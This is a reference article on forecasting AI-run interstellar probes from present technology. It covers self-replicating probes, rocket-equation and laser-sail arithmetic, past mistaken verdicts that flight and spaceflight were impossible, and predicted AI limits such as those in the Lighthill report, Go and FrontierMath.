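# Predicting future AI probes from present-day technology

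## Probes run by AI and the kinds of limit a forecast can assume

An AI probe is an uncrewed spacecraft whose on-board AI makes its decisions without direction from home. Nobody has yet sent one to another star, so researchers have to estimate its mass, speed and visibility to telescopes, usually starting from existing technology such as rockets, computers, solar panels and factories. Two estimates of mass differ by a factor of nearly nine million. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, put a probe with the computing power of a human brain at about 260 tonnes, counting only the part that reaches the target star. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, settled on 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms, for a machine that would land in another galaxy and build copies of itself there.

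The two probes have different jobs, which explains some of the gap, but most of it comes from what each paper carried over from existing technology. Hein assumed solar cells and radiators that exist or soon will, extrapolated past computing trends a few decades ahead, and noted that radically new technology could allow a much smaller probe with the same capability. Armstrong and Sandberg used seeds and bacteria as their guide, assuming that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does. They also considered an upper bound of 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design that Robert Freitas based on the spacecraft and factory concepts of his day. When Hein turned to probes that other species might build, he dropped his own engineering assumptions and used proposed physical limits on computation, which are many orders of magnitude beyond his earlier figures. These forecasts therefore depend heavily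 on which limits of present machines they assume will still apply to future ones.

### Probes that decide for themselves and probes that copy themselves

Present-day spacecraft have a little independence. A probe can put itself into safe mode after a navigation failure, and a Mars rover will stop or back away from an unexpected obstacle. But Hein and Baxter (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that a spacecraft in a truly new situation waits for orders from mission control. At Alpha Centauri, a little over four light years away, a probe would wait more than eight years for an answer. On its own, a probe approaching that double star would have to carry out a complicated sequence of manoeuvres to enter orbit, release smaller probes, coordinate their reports to Earth and cope with any fault.

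How intelligent a probe must be depends on its mission, and Hein and Baxter distinguish four types. An Explorer carries out a science programme fixed before launch, in a system that astronomers have already studied from afar. A Philosopher devises its own research in unfamiliar surroundings and can make sub-probes or replicas from local material. A Founder builds on a large scale, for instance a habitat ready for human settlers, and an Ambassador handles a first meeting with another intelligence. For the Explorer, they had in mind 2018 software, with a pre-trained neural network to recognise features and a genetic algorithm (a search procedure that varies and selects candidate solutions) to order tasks. They argued that such a system would achieve almost none of its goals in surroundings unlike its training data. This conclusion applies to software with a fixed repertoire, not to the Philosopher,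 which is defined by its ability to deal with the unforeseen.

A self-replicating probe is one that builds copies of itself from local material. Many authors call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who introduced the idea of self-copying machines in 1948–49. His universal constructor is a machine that can build another machine from instructions, which Hein and Baxter write as

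$$I_b + M_a \to M_b$$

Here $M_a$ is the constructor, $I_b$ the instructions and $M_b$ the product. The scheme allows $M_b$ to be a second $M_a$. If the constructor receives a description of itself, builds the machine described and gives that machine a copy of the description, the new machine can repeat the process.

Armstrong and Sandberg use "replicator" for the part that does the copying and "probe" for everything that leaves the launcher, including the rocket that slows it down at its destination. Their 30-gram figure is the mass of the replicator alone.

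What a replicator would look like depends heavily on what one compares it with. People tend to picture something like a bacterium, a single body that moves about and somehow divides. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, distrusted this habit and quoted Keith Wiley's complaint about an "inherent and frequently unconscious biological bias". Starting instead from what he called present technology, he arrived at a collection of equipment: robots that explore and gather raw materials, a slow assembler that turns the materials into components, and a large factory, built on site, that makes more robots and assemblers. The part that travels would have a mass of about ten million tonnes, including its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg used an acorn as their comparison, which weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a factory that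 makes acorns. Barlow's warning is fair against anybody who assumes that machines must mutate and breed as microbes do, but comparing a replicator to a factory also brings in assumptions of its own.

### The Fermi question

Most of this literature grew out of a dispute about extraterrestrial life. The physicist Enrico Fermi once asked his lunch companions, "Where is everybody?" According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" II*, he supposed that interstellar travel was not feasible or that travellers had never found Earth, rather than that nobody existed. The astronomer Michael Hart argued for the stronger conclusion in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He began from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no visitors from space live here. He reasoned that other intelligent beings in the galaxy would eventually have achieved space travel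 and colonised it, and concluded, in the text that *Extraterrestrials* (1995) reprints, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist."

Probes soon became central to the argument. In 1960 Ronald Bracewell had proposed that a civilisation might make contact by sending a physical probe instead of a radio signal. The obvious objection was expense, since the Milky Way has some 250 billion stars. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler answered it with von Neumann's self-copying machine. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, Tipler's senders pay for only a few probes, enough to ensure that at least one copies itself in another system. The copies then spread to other stars at no further cost to the senders.

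In a sentence quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Tipler oddly combines "present-day rocket technology" with a self-replicating constructor of roughly human intelligence, which he expected within a century. By his estimate, the two together could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

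So Tipler froze rockets at the level of his own time while he let AI and manufacturing run ahead. For his purpose this was legitimate. He needed only an upper bound on the time, and any better rocket would have shortened it. Barlow's later arithmetic shows how the bound works. Let the probes travel at speed $v_p$ in hops of length $h_m$, and let each new colony need a time $T_R$ before it sends out probes of its own. The frontier of exploration then advances at

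$$v_e = \frac{v_p}{1 + v_p T_R / h_m}$$

If probes travel at one per cent of the speed of light, hop 100 light years at a time and spend 1,000 years building at each stop, $v_p T_R / h_m$ is 0.1. The frontier then moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and covers the galaxy in about ten million years. Much slower probes could also cover the galaxy in much less time than its age. Centauri Dreams cites a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright in which probes at speeds like those of the Voyager spacecraft reach every star within two billion years.

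Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and they worried that replicating probes might mutate and consume the galaxy. Barlow adds that Fermi's question is a paradox only if one assumes that intelligent life is common, and that there is no information about whether it is.

Tipler used the rockets of his day as a lower limit, assuming that future probes would be at least as good. This requires little more than that people remember how to build rockets. Many forecasts instead use the performance of existing rockets as an upper limit, which requires a reason why improvement should stop.

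### When an argument from present machines holds

People who treat present performance as a limit on future machines are usually arguing by analogy. They reason that present machines have some limit L and future machines will resemble them, so future machines will have L too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, by Paul Bartha, gives the general pattern: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects and has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. Both good and bad analogies fit this pattern, and nobody has found a rule that separates them by form alone.

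Counting resemblances does not separate them either. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes suggest by analogy that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so this additional resemblance weakens the case, and the ancient planet is the better candidate for life.

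The strength of an analogy depends on how the shared features are connected with the one being inferred. Mary Hesse, whose 1966 study of models in science shaped the modern discussion, required that the connection be causal in the source and that the target not be known to lack the properties essential to it. For example, physicists long and usefully treated the conduction of heat as the flow of a fluid, until they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Bartha finds Hesse's conditions somewhat too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, based on twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Bartha therefore also accepts clear connections that are not causal, as long as no critical difference between source and target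 is known.

A forecaster generally has to judge whether a limit on present machines will apply to a future one by finding what causes the limit and asking whether that cause would still operate. Present probes wait for orders because their software cannot handle novelty. An AI probe of the Philosopher type can handle novelty, so this limit does not carry over to it. Signal delay would still affect such a probe because it results from the finite speed of light.

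This test can still mislead. *The Material Theory of Induction*, by the philosopher John Norton, lists analogies that failed even though they had a good causal connection in the source. Sound needs air to carry it and water waves need water, so it was reasonable to expect that light waves need a medium too, which physicists called the ether. The idea lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. Physicists needed new facts about light to find the mistake, because more careful logic would not have exposed it. In Norton's view, each analogy is only as good as the particular fact that warrants it.

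A forecaster cannot examine a future AI probe, but can know some things about it in advance. The probe will obey the laws of nature, and if its builders choose a rocket, it will behave as rockets do. The forecaster has much less evidence about what the builders will know and what they will be able to afford.

### Physical limits, design limits and current constraints

These differences suggest sorting limits into three kinds. This classification is original to this reference, and later sections apply it to particular predictions. Armstrong and Sandberg draw a simpler contrast between known physical limits and known engineering techniques that fall far short of them.

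A physical limit is a bound that the laws of nature set for every design. For example, no probe can travel faster than light, so none will get from Earth to Alpha Centauri in less than four years, as measured on Earth. A forecast that assumes such a limit is as secure as the physics behind it, which is usually very secure, but not always. Hein notes that the status of several proposed limits to computation is disputed.

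Other limits, called design limits, follow from physics only after the builders have chosen a particular design. A rocket that carries its own fuel has to accelerate the fuel it has not yet burnt, so the fuel it needs rises steeply with the speed it must reach, however clever its builders are. A craft pushed by a fixed launcher avoids this problem during launch, which is why Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching their probes that way. The limit still applies to braking, because their probes slow down with rockets on arrival and have to carry the fuel for that the whole way.

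A current constraint is a bound set by today's performance, cost or know-how. Hein's radiators, which get rid of about one kilowatt of heat per kilogram, are an example. The figure depends partly on physics, because a machine in space that does not throw material away can lose heat only by radiating it, and radiating a lot of heat takes a large surface. But the laws of radiation do not determine how much a square metre of radiator must weigh. Engineering estimates contain many numbers like this that combine physical law with present practice, and it helps to separate the two before projecting the numbers a century ahead.

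If an AI does its own engineering, current constraints are the least safe of the three kinds of limit to assume in a forecast. They result from what engineers know at a given time, the tools they have, and the money and years they have put into a problem. An AI that designs, tests and manufactures would change these causes. In Hesse's terms, present and future machines would then differ in the property that produces the limit, and the analogy would lose its support. The AI could not change a physical limit, and it could overcome a design limit only if physics permits another design that does the same job. Armstrong and Sandberg make a far-reaching assumption of this kind, that any task that can be performed can also be automated, including building new factories, so scale alone would not stop anyone with enough time, equipment and energy.

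A constraint may hold even if the analogy used to argue for it fails. The mass of a radiator might shrink by a third or a thousandfold, and finding out which means studying how far the present figure is from the nearest physical limit, whether any known design would close the gap, and what it would take to make one. Some constraints that seem to come from inexperience may turn out to be close to a physical limit that nobody has yet worked out. Even a very capable engineer, human or artificial, may need experiments that take time and materials that are hard to get. Armstrong and Sandberg say of molecular machinery that showing it to be possible under current physics is the easy part, and that estimating when, how and if anyone could build it is "a far more subtle task". Predicting that AI will remove a constraint requires evidence just as much as predicting that the constraint will stay, because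 both are forecasts about a machine nobody has examined.

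## Calculations that ruled out flight, Moon rockets and star travel

Several eminent scientists calculated that certain machines were impossible to build, but people later built them. These calculations are useful for forecasting AI probes because we can now identify the wrong input and ask whether it was a law of nature, a design choice or just the performance of the technology of the day. Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer and early promoter of spaceflight, collected many such verdicts in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces long extracts from the 1999 edition. Working machines have since refuted the verdicts on aeroplanes and Moon rockets. The verdicts on star travel are harder to judge because their arithmetic still holds and nobody has yet made the journey.

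### Newcomb's flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, compared two flying machines that were identical except that one was twice as large in every dimension. Weight grows with the cube of the dimensions and wing area only with the square, so the larger machine has eight times the weight and four times the wing area. Its engine gives more than four times the power, but less than eight. Thinner parts would save weight but weaken the machine. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, that a watchmaker would build it, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

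The geometry is correct, and aircraft designers still have to reckon with it. But the lift on a wing also depends on speed:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_L$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The double-sized machine has twice the weight on each square metre of wing, so $v^2$ must double and the machine must fly about 41 per cent faster. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, the engine must supply about eleven times the power for eight times the weight. Newcomb was right that size is a disadvantage, but he treated it as ruling out a machine that could carry a man. Whether one could depended on how much power an engine could deliver per kilogram, which he never estimated. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of December 1903 weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot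 and flew with an engine of about 12 horsepower.

Newcomb thought a man-carrying machine would need a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. That sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so the metal could be at most about two and a half times as dense as water, a little less dense than aluminium. In 1901 the weight was nearly achievable, and the stiffness was out of reach only because Newcomb wanted it from a flat sheet. The Wrights got theirs from two cloth-covered wings braced against each other with struts and wire.

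Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the article, shows that he still regarded the cube law as the fundamental difficulty. He also raised the problem of landing, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints. Speed alone holds an aeroplane up, so a pilot who slows down starts to fall, and once he stops "he falls a dead mass." In 1901 Newcomb had likewise expected any engine failure to be fatal. He left out gliding, in which an aeroplane without power comes down at a shallow angle and the pilot can land it at speed and let it run to a halt. Newcomb could have known this, because the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides in the 1890s before one of them killed him.

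Newcomb limited his verdict to "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force", and he was hopeful about unknown ones. In 1901 he speculated about controlling gravity. Two years later, in a line that Today in Science History quotes, he thought the twentieth century would likely bring natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. But he did not see how much engineers might still do with known physics. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his verdict once aeroplanes were crossing half a continent. By Clarke's account, Newcomb had by then retreated to claiming that an aeroplane could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

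### Bickerton's calories and the rocket equation

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a professor and populariser of science, argued that nobody could shoot anything at the Moon. To escape the Earth, a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles per second, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of kinetic energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, contains less than 1,500 calories per gram. So even with nothing to carry, the explosive had less than a tenth of the energy it needed to escape.

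Both figures are about right, but Clarke, in Arsov's extracts, says Bickerton made two mistakes in using them. First, he based his calculation on nitroglycerine. A rocket needs energy rather than explosive violence, and kerosene burnt with liquid oxygen gives more energy per gram. Second, and worse, he compared the energy in a gram of fuel with the energy a gram needs to leave the Earth, as if all the fuel had to leave. A rocket burns most of its fuel close to the Earth. The Soviet Lunik II, which struck the Moon in 1959, burnt several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen to deliver half a ton.

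Clarke replied that ten pounds of nitroglycerine would therefore be the least that could launch one pound. The true minimum is higher, because the exhaust carries off part of the energy. Engineers find it with the rocket equation, which Centauri Dreams' *From the Moon to the Stars* (2019) credits to the Russian mathematician Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. According to the contents list of Tsiolkovskiy's *Works on Rocket Technology* (1947), he was already treating the relationship of a rocket's masses in 1903, the year of Newcomb's second article. Suppose that a rocket of mass $m$ throws out a small mass $dm$ at exhaust speed $v_e$. By conservation of momentum it gains speed $v_e\,dm/m$. Adding up these gains over the whole burn gives

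$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}, \qquad \frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the total change of speed and $m_0/m_1$ is the mass ratio, the rocket's mass before the burn divided by its mass after it.

By Bickerton's own numbers, if nitroglycerine turned all its energy into the motion of its exhaust, the gases would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second. The equation then gives a mass ratio of about 24 for reaching 11.3 kilometres per second, or 24 pounds on the ground for each pound sent away. A real rocket would need a much higher ratio, because engines waste energy, tanks have weight and gravity pulls throughout the climb, but this makes the launch expensive rather than impossible. The American physicist Robert Goddard had already studied the problem. His *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919) set out to find the smallest starting mass that would get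 one pound to any desired height. He launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket on 16 March 1926, the year of Bickerton's proof. It weighed ten pounds and rose 41 feet, according to the editor's note to Goddard's *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921).

A generation later, the astronomer Fred Hoyle explained in *Exploring the Solar System* why rocket forecasts could differ so widely. He named exhaust speed as the "one overwhelming factor" in a rocket's performance. The required mass ratio grows exponentially with the change of speed divided by the exhaust speed, so doubling the exhaust speed reduces the ratio to its square root. A mission that needs a ratio of 1,000,000 with one fuel needs only 1,000 with a fuel whose exhaust is twice as fast. Similarly, a forecaster who overestimates the required change of speed by a factor of two gets the square of the correct mass ratio.

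### Campbell's million tons

In January 1941 the *Philosophical Magazine* published "Rocket Flight to the Moon" by J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer at the University of Alberta. According to Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back, a ratio of about two billion to one. The Saturn V rocket that carried the Apollo astronauts weighed roughly 3,000 tonnes at take-off, and a capsule of about five tonnes came home, a ratio of about 600 to one.

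Clarke had no complaint about the mathematics. He blamed the assumptions: a route that wasted energy, and an acceleration so low that the rocket would spend most of its fuel merely holding itself up. A simplified case shows how much this matters. Let a rocket climb straight up with net acceleration $a$ against gravity $g$. To gain speed $v$ it needs a time $v/a$, and in that time gravity takes away $gv/a$. The engine must therefore supply

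$$\Delta v = v\left(1 + \frac{g}{a}\right)$$

The engine has to supply one and a half times the final speed at a net acceleration of $2g$, and three times the final speed at $g/2$. Tripling the exponent cubes the mass ratio, so a ratio of 20 becomes 8,000. If the whole Moon trip is treated as a single burn, Campbell's ratio corresponds to an exponent of about 21.5 and the Saturn V's to about 6.4. His assumptions made the exponent a little more than three times too large, which made his mass ratio more than three million times too large.

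Other calculations for chemical fuels gave far smaller figures. The British Interplanetary Society finished a two-year study of a crewed Moon landing in 1939, according to io9's *The Union Jack on the Moon*. Spaceflight Histories gives the design's weight as 1,000 tons, with one ton reaching the lunar surface. In the newspaper report *Just Moonshine*, A. D. Ross, a professor in Western Australia, described a 5,000-ton ship with a 20-ton cabin. The ship would burn liquid oxygen and hydrogen in three successive charges of 4,000, 400 and 60 tons. Time's *Interplanetary Travel* cited a calculation that a 100-ton spaceship needs nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen to leave the Earth, a mass ratio of about 81. By the rocket equation, that implies an exhaust speed of about 2.5 kilometres per second, which is sensible for those fuels.

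Not all of these designs were good. The British ship used solid fuel, which Spaceflight Histories considers its most impractical feature. But a reader in 1941 could have seen that competent people were using the same physics and getting answers that differed by a factor of thousands or more. A gap that wide is a reason to examine the assumptions about the route and the engine, which nobody had to accept.

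### Purcell, von Hoerner and the return trip to a star

Twenty years later, two physicists applied the rocket equation to interstellar travel. Edward Purcell, a Nobel laureate, did so in a 1960 lecture at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner did so in a 1962 paper in *Science*. Both were interested in contact with other civilisations and concluded that it would have to come by radio.

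At speeds close to that of light, the theory of relativity changes the equation to

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{c/2v_e}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\beta$ is the ship's final speed as a fraction of it. The best possible exhaust is light itself, so that $v_e = c$. Matter and antimatter, which turn completely into energy when they meet, could in principle supply it. For a final speed of 0.99c the mass ratio is then $\sqrt{199}$, or about 14. Purcell, however, wanted his travellers back. A return trip takes four burns: to speed up, to stop at the star, to speed up again and to stop at home. Each burn has to push the fuel for all the later ones, so the ratios multiply, and 14 to the fourth power is about 40,000. A ten-ton payload would need 400,000 tons at departure, half of it antimatter. To start off at the acceleration of ordinary gravity, the ship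 would have to emit about $10^{18}$ watts of gamma rays, several times the power of all the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

Nuclear fusion does far worse. Turning hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent of the mass as energy, which limits the exhaust speed to roughly an eighth of the speed of light. One burn to 0.99c needs a mass ratio of 1.6 billion. Four burns need a ratio of about $6 \times 10^{36}$, so the ten-ton payload would need fuel with the mass of about thirty billion Suns. Purcell called such a voyage preposterous and said elementary mechanics forced the conclusion on him.

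Von Hoerner added the weight of the engine. He imagined a ship with a ten-ton payload and ten tons of machinery, accelerating at 1 g to 0.98c. With fuel for that one burn, the ship would weigh about 200 tons at the start and would have to emit about $6 \times 10^{14}$ watts. Each kilogram of engine would therefore have to handle about 60 gigawatts, the output of several dozen large power stations. He concluded that space travel would remain confined to the home planetary system for any civilisation, however advanced.

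Nobody has found a mistake in this arithmetic, but the mass ratios depend enormously on the mission. The same formula gives much lower ratios for slower ships and shorter itineraries.

| Mission | Ideal fusion exhaust | Ideal antimatter exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99c, out and back, four burns | 6 × 10³⁶ | 40,000 |
| 0.99c, one way with a stop, two burns | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 199 |
| 0.5c, one way with a stop, two burns | 6,561 | 3 |
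| 0.1c, one way with a stop, two burns | 5 | 1.2 |

An uncrewed probe does not need to return, and it can take more than forty years to reach Alpha Centauri. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe powered by ideal fusion would need four tons of fuel for every ton that arrives, including the fuel to stop. A lighter payload would need the same ratio but proportionally less fuel, and a one-gram payload has a ten-millionth of the mass of Purcell's ten tons. Purcell's numbers are a strong argument against people touring the universe in spacesuits, which was the idea he was mocking. Von Hoerner's calculation set a design limit for fast ships that carry their own fuel, but he presented it as a physical limit on everybody.

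A low mass ratio alone does not make the slow probe buildable. To reach 0.1c in about ten years, its fusion engine would have to put nearly two megawatts into the exhaust for each kilogram of ship at departure. If only a thousandth as much stayed on board as heat, the radiators that Hein assumed, at one kilowatt per kilogram, would have to weigh nearly twice as much as the whole ship. At this speed, the main obstacle is shedding heat with current technology, rather than carrying enough fuel. Builders could accelerate more gently, waste less heat or make lighter radiators, but nobody has yet built a fusion rocket to test these options.

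### Leaving the fuel at home

The rocket equation applies only to a craft that carries what it throws out. Robert Bussard proposed in 1960 that a ship might instead gather its fuel on the way. Another escape is to leave the energy source behind and push the craft with light. The physicist Robert Forward worked this out in detail in a paper of 1984 on laser-pushed sails. Light carries momentum, and a mirror that reflects a beam of power $P$ feels a force of

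$$F = \frac{2P}{c}$$

The force is tiny. A gigawatt of laser power gives less than 7 newtons, about the weight of a bag of sugar. But the craft carries no fuel, so its starting mass doesn't have to grow exponentially with its final speed. Well below the speed of light, doubling that speed means leaving the laser on for twice as long, whereas a rocket would have to square its mass ratio.

In Forward's simplest mission, a 65-gigawatt laser would push a one-ton probe, with a sail 3.6 kilometres across, to 0.11c in about three years. He also found a way to bring a crew back. Near the target star, the outer part of the sail would detach and reflect the beam onto the front of the inner part, slowing it down, and a similar manoeuvre would start the journey home. The crew could make the round trip Purcell required without carrying any fuel. But the crewed mission would need a laser of about 43,000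 terawatts, roughly two thousand times the power humanity uses, and a lens a thousand kilometres wide to focus it.

In a 2016 paper, Philip Lubin, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed a smaller version of the scheme. He replaced the giant laser and lens with a large array of small lasers working in step, and the one-ton probe with a wafer weighing about a gram. The array would accelerate the wafer to about a quarter of the speed of light in about ten minutes. The same year, the investor Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a programme with a promised 100 million dollars for research on gram-sized probes that would fly past Alpha Centauri at a fifth of the speed of light.

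Starshot's 100-gigawatt laser beam would push a perfect mirror with a force of about 670 newtons. If the sail and its payload weighed two grams together, they would accelerate at about 34,000 times ordinary gravity and reach 0.2c in roughly three minutes, more than five million kilometres from the start. The laser would put out about five gigawatt-hours in that time. That much energy is affordable, but the power equals the output of about a hundred large power stations, and it all has to land on a sail perhaps four metres wide.

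The design still has unsolved problems. The light hitting the sail would be more than four million times as intense as sunlight at the Earth, so even if the sail absorbed only one part in 100,000, it would take in tens of kilowatts of heat per square metre. The sail also has to stay centred on the beam without tearing or tumbling. On the way, each hydrogen atom in its path would strike it with an energy of about 19 million electronvolts, enough to damage electronics, and a grain of dust could do far more damage. The probe could not stop at its destination, and at 0.2c it would cover the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 42 minutes, so its visit would last hours. A device weighing a gram or so would then have to send its pictures across more than four light years.

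Laboratory work on sails advanced in 2025, though it is still at an early stage. A group at the California Institute of Technology measured the push of a laser on a silicon nitride membrane 50 nanometres thick and 40 micrometres wide, hung from tiny springs. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Brown University made a reflective sheet of the same material, 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres on each side, patterned with more than a billion holes. Starshot's sail would have several thousand times that area. A solid sheet of that area and 200 nanometres thick would weigh about ten grams, so the holes would have to remove most of the material or the sheet would have to be even thinner.

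Scientific American reported in 2025 that Starshot was on hold and had spent only a small part of the promised money. This does not show that von Hoerner was right, since programmes can stop for lack of funds or interest even when no law of physics prevents them from succeeding. But the laser sail is so far only a design on paper, which is much weaker evidence against him than the Wrights' aeroplane was against Newcomb.

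### Nerve, imagination and the verdicts that nobody collects

Clarke sorted mistaken verdicts into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept their implications. In a failure of imagination, he handles the known facts correctly but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints the chapter with Clarke's examples of the second kind. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, but the spectroscope later revealed it. The physicist Ernest Rutherford ridiculed the idea of harnessing the energy of the atom because he did not foresee a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start.

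Clarke counted Newcomb's error as a failure of nerve because earlier writers had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. He seems right about the facts, but "nerve" is a poor description of the problem, since Newcomb did not understand how a wing behaves. Bickerton and Campbell also had the facts they needed in print, but Bickerton compared the wrong two quantities and Campbell chose a bad trajectory. A colleague who checked how they had set up their calculations would have helped them more than courage.

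Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, is a better example of failed nerve. In May 1945 he told the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel, and he let his listeners conclude that it was impracticable. According to Clarke, anyone who knew that the atomic bomb weighed five tons could work out that a rocket to carry it between continents would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 tons for the German V-2. The Soviet Union built a rocket of that size and used it to reach space first. Cherwell was right about the fuel but misjudged what a government would pay for.

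Purcell and von Hoerner fit neither class neatly. They did not lack nerve, since they had the facts and followed them a long way. One might call it a failure of imagination that neither considered propelling a craft with a beam from home, and von Hoerner had less excuse than Purcell, whose lecture came in the same year as the first working laser. But Clarke's second class requires that the vital fact be undiscovered, and the momentum of light had long been known. They treated one design as if it were the only one, a mistake that people with plenty of nerve and imagination can make.

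Clarke drew his first law from his collection of mistaken predictions. It holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. That is a claim about frequency, and a list of mistakes cannot support it because it leaves out the times when the scientist was right. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. It was right about all of them, and Clarke himself dismissed perpetual motion in passing as a "wild-and-woolly dream". Few people collect correct verdicts like these, since nothing happens afterwards to make a story.

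He also held that anything theoretically possible will come about if people desire it greatly enough. No evidence could disprove this, because any failure can be blamed on a lack of desire. His own predictions were also too optimistic. The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* quotes his 1963 prediction that within a few generations all serious astronomy would take place in space or on the Moon, but astronomers are still building their largest telescopes on mountaintops.

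The sceptics had noticed the weakness in this kind of reasoning before Clarke made his collection. In 1936 the astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature*. The book reminded readers that people once thought aeroplanes impossible, and Woolley replied that the analogy might mislead. He was wrong about rockets, but the analogy was weak because the success of aeroplanes gives no information about the energy in rocket fuel. Newcomb had made the same point in 1901, in the article in which he ruled out the aeroplane. He refused to infer from the wonders of the nineteenth century that nothing was impossible. His examples included squaring the circle, which mathematicians had by then proved impossible, and a recent attempt, paid for by Congress, to bring down rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky, and he was right about both.

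## Limits predicted for AI and how technology forecasts have fared

An AI probe needs both a rocket or sail to carry it and a computer that can cope with surprises, so anyone who forecasts such probes must also forecast AI. Hein remarked in 2016 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, was decades away. People have made forecasts like this since the 1950s. Some predicted limits that AI later passed, and others predicted machines that arrived decades late or have yet to arrive.

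### Predicted limits that AI has passed

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that no part of the field had achieved what its researchers had promised, and he put much of the blame on what mathematicians call the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by trying out every sequence of moves, with $b$ choices at each step and $d$ steps, has to examine

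$$N = b^d$$

sequences. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves counting both sides, which gives roughly $10^{123}$ possible games. No computer will ever search them all. Lighthill rated the chess programs of his day as equal to a good club amateur, and British funding for AI shrank after his report. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

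Lighthill was right that exhaustive search leads to a combinatorial explosion, but this limits only programs designed to search that way. Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored each position with rules that chess experts had helped to write.

The board game Go seemed too complex for this method because it has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns, which gives roughly $10^{360}$ games. Nobody knew how to write good rules for scoring a position either. In July 1997, weeks after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Go programs were weak enough at the time to make his forecast plausible. A year later Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won.

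Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016, less than 19 years after Hut's forecast. One of its neural networks picked out the few moves worth considering, and another estimated who was winning, so the program searched only a tiny part of the tree of possible games, which was as large as ever. Like von Hoerner on star travel, Hut wrongly assumed that a difficulty for one kind of machine applied to all of them.

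AI has passed more recently predicted limits sooner. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest, expected AI to take at least several years to solve them. Epoch later added a harder level, Tier 4. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent that month and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

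These two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so some of the rise may come from the corrections, though they are very unlikely to account for most of it.

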